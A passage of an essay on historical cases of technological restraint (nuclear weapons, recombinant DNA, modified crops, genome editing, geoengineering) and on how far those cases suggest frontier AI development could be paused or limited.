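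In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas describes about 20 cases of technological restraint. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. A bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas concludes that restraint has been imperfect but more common than people at the time often expected, and that its causes included treaties, public pressure and bureaucratic quarrels.

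Some of his examples are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of that period also limited electric cars to a short range. He lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but many historians now think the government controlled guns without banning them. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, a version of the same essay, he calls the work an "initial primer" and says he has not concluded that restraint is the right strategy for AI.

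AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, chose a narrower question. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then pick a promising one to study. They have completed three:

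| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition and costly safety rules |
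| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards bear the blame for harm but not for delay |

These estimates, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mentions only "many thousands" of lives in the vaccine case. It also gives the best reason to doubt all three cases: the people who held back might not have received the benefits. For example, a company that builds a nuclear plant is not paid for preventing lung disease.

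Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when tighter rules and public opposition reduced construction, giving companies fewer chances to learn from building. Restricting the release of AI models could similarly slow development because developers use revenue from released models to train new ones, though they can also improve a model a great deal without releasing it.

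Restraint by a small scientific community can end suddenly. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### The selection problem

These lists don't show how often restraint succeeds, because Maas and AI Impacts looked for successes and neither list includes the total number of attempts. If 160 attempts to restrain a technology had succeeded, the success rate would be 80% out of 200 attempts but only 8% out of 2,000.

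Maas thinks the lists of technologies that societies held back are more likely to be too short than too long. Weapons that nobody built get less attention than weapons that arms control failed to stop. Historians may also assume that a project was abandoned because it could never have worked, when officials stopped it because of the risk.

But it is also easy to mistake dropping an unprofitable project for restraint. Governments and companies drop such projects all the time, and they prefer to cite ethical reasons rather than financial ones. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the technology made money in places that went ahead with it. American farmers profited from modified crops, so Europe gave up something valuable. Concorde's owners never recovered its development costs, so the United States probably gave up nothing valuable by not building its own supersonic airliner.

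The count for nuclear weapons is closer to complete. Maas reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes. Ten countries have built a bomb, so about 70% of the programmes stopped short of one. However, many of those governments gave up under American pressure or in return for American protection. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained themselves much less than they restrained other countries, and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

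### Conditions for restraint, and how frontier AI compares

The table shows which conditions each case met. It cannot show which conditions caused restraint to last, because there are only five cases and the five conditions often occur together.

| Case | Few able to do it | Easy to see | Modest profits | Shared fear | Good substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–79 | Yes, at first | No | Yes, at the time | Yes, among scientists | Safer bacteria | Held until scientists relaxed it |
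| US supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ordinary jets | Held for over 50 years |
| Modified crops in the EU | Yes, a few seed companies | Yes | No, for many farmers | Yes, in Europe | Ordinary seed | Held for growing, not for imports |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | Yes, so far | Yes | Embryo testing | One known breach |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Little military use | Partly | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Major secret breach |
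| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | |

**Few capable actors.** Frontier AI meets this condition well today, since a handful of companies build the leading models and depend on even fewer chip suppliers. This will become less true as open-weight developers improve and training gets cheaper. Having few actors also isn't enough by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention could achieve most of its purpose if just two superpowers stopped making the weapons, but one of them, the Soviet Union, secretly continued.

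A frontier data centre is far easier to find than a germ laboratory, but outsiders cannot easily tell what it is being used for. A binding limit on AI would need inspections. Without them, AI would be in much the same position as biology in 1975.

Profits were modest in the cases that went well, and this is where AI differs most from them. In 1974 no company sold a product made with recombinant DNA, and scientists depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. Frontier AI developers have paying customers and private investors. AI Impacts compared its cases with annual AI funding of about $100 billion, a figure from around 2023. Four companies together planned more than seven times that much in capital spending for 2026. Maas adds that a project is easier to abandon if it earns nothing until it is finished, whereas each new AI model can earn money while the next is being developed.

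**Shared fear.** In 2022, Maas thought public aversion to AI was weak or absent. It has since grown a great deal, and the heads of several leading AI companies say they are afraid of what they are building. But while the biologists of 1974 mostly agreed about what they feared, the American president dismisses the warnings about AI. The history of genetically modified crops suggests that when governments disagree about a danger, one side holds back and the other carries on.

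**Substitutes.** People who want help with letters or medical research can use today's models or more specialised ones, much as airline passengers could keep flying on ordinary jets. But an older model is a poor substitute for a better one when a company or an army is trying to beat a rival.

AI also differs in how much failure people could tolerate. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. If one AI system could endanger everyone, as some researchers fear, restraint as successful as that on genome editing would not be enough. If the dangers grow with the number of systems in use, an imperfect limit would still prevent much of the harm.

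Based on these cases, a pause in AI development of months or a few years looks realistic, since recombinant DNA research had one and AI still has few frontier developers. The cases give much less reason to think a technology this profitable could be held back for decades. The closest example is Europe's halt to genetically modified crops, which worked only within Europe.

### Small groups that set the pace

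Small groups have sometimes set the pace of a technology. About a dozen scientists stopped a class of experiments around the world in 1974, and five city councillors stopped some of them in Cambridge two years later. Small groups have also sped up a technology. He Jiankui, with only a small team, went ahead with work that most of his profession had agreed to avoid.

They succeeded for different reasons. Berg and his co-signers were among the few people who could do the experiments, and their field respected them. The Cambridge councillors had legal authority over the laboratories. Shurcliff's league and Meselson had neither advantage, so they had to persuade Congress or the president, who made the decision. Greenpeace likewise needed supermarkets and governments to act.

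AI campaigners outside the companies are in a position like Shurcliff's. The employees who signed the July letter are closer to Berg, but biologists in 1974 largely chose their own experiments, whereas AI researchers work with chips owned by employers who answer to investors. Local voters resemble the Cambridge council but have less control over the result, because a company can build its next data centre in another state, while Harvard could not easily move its biology department to another town.
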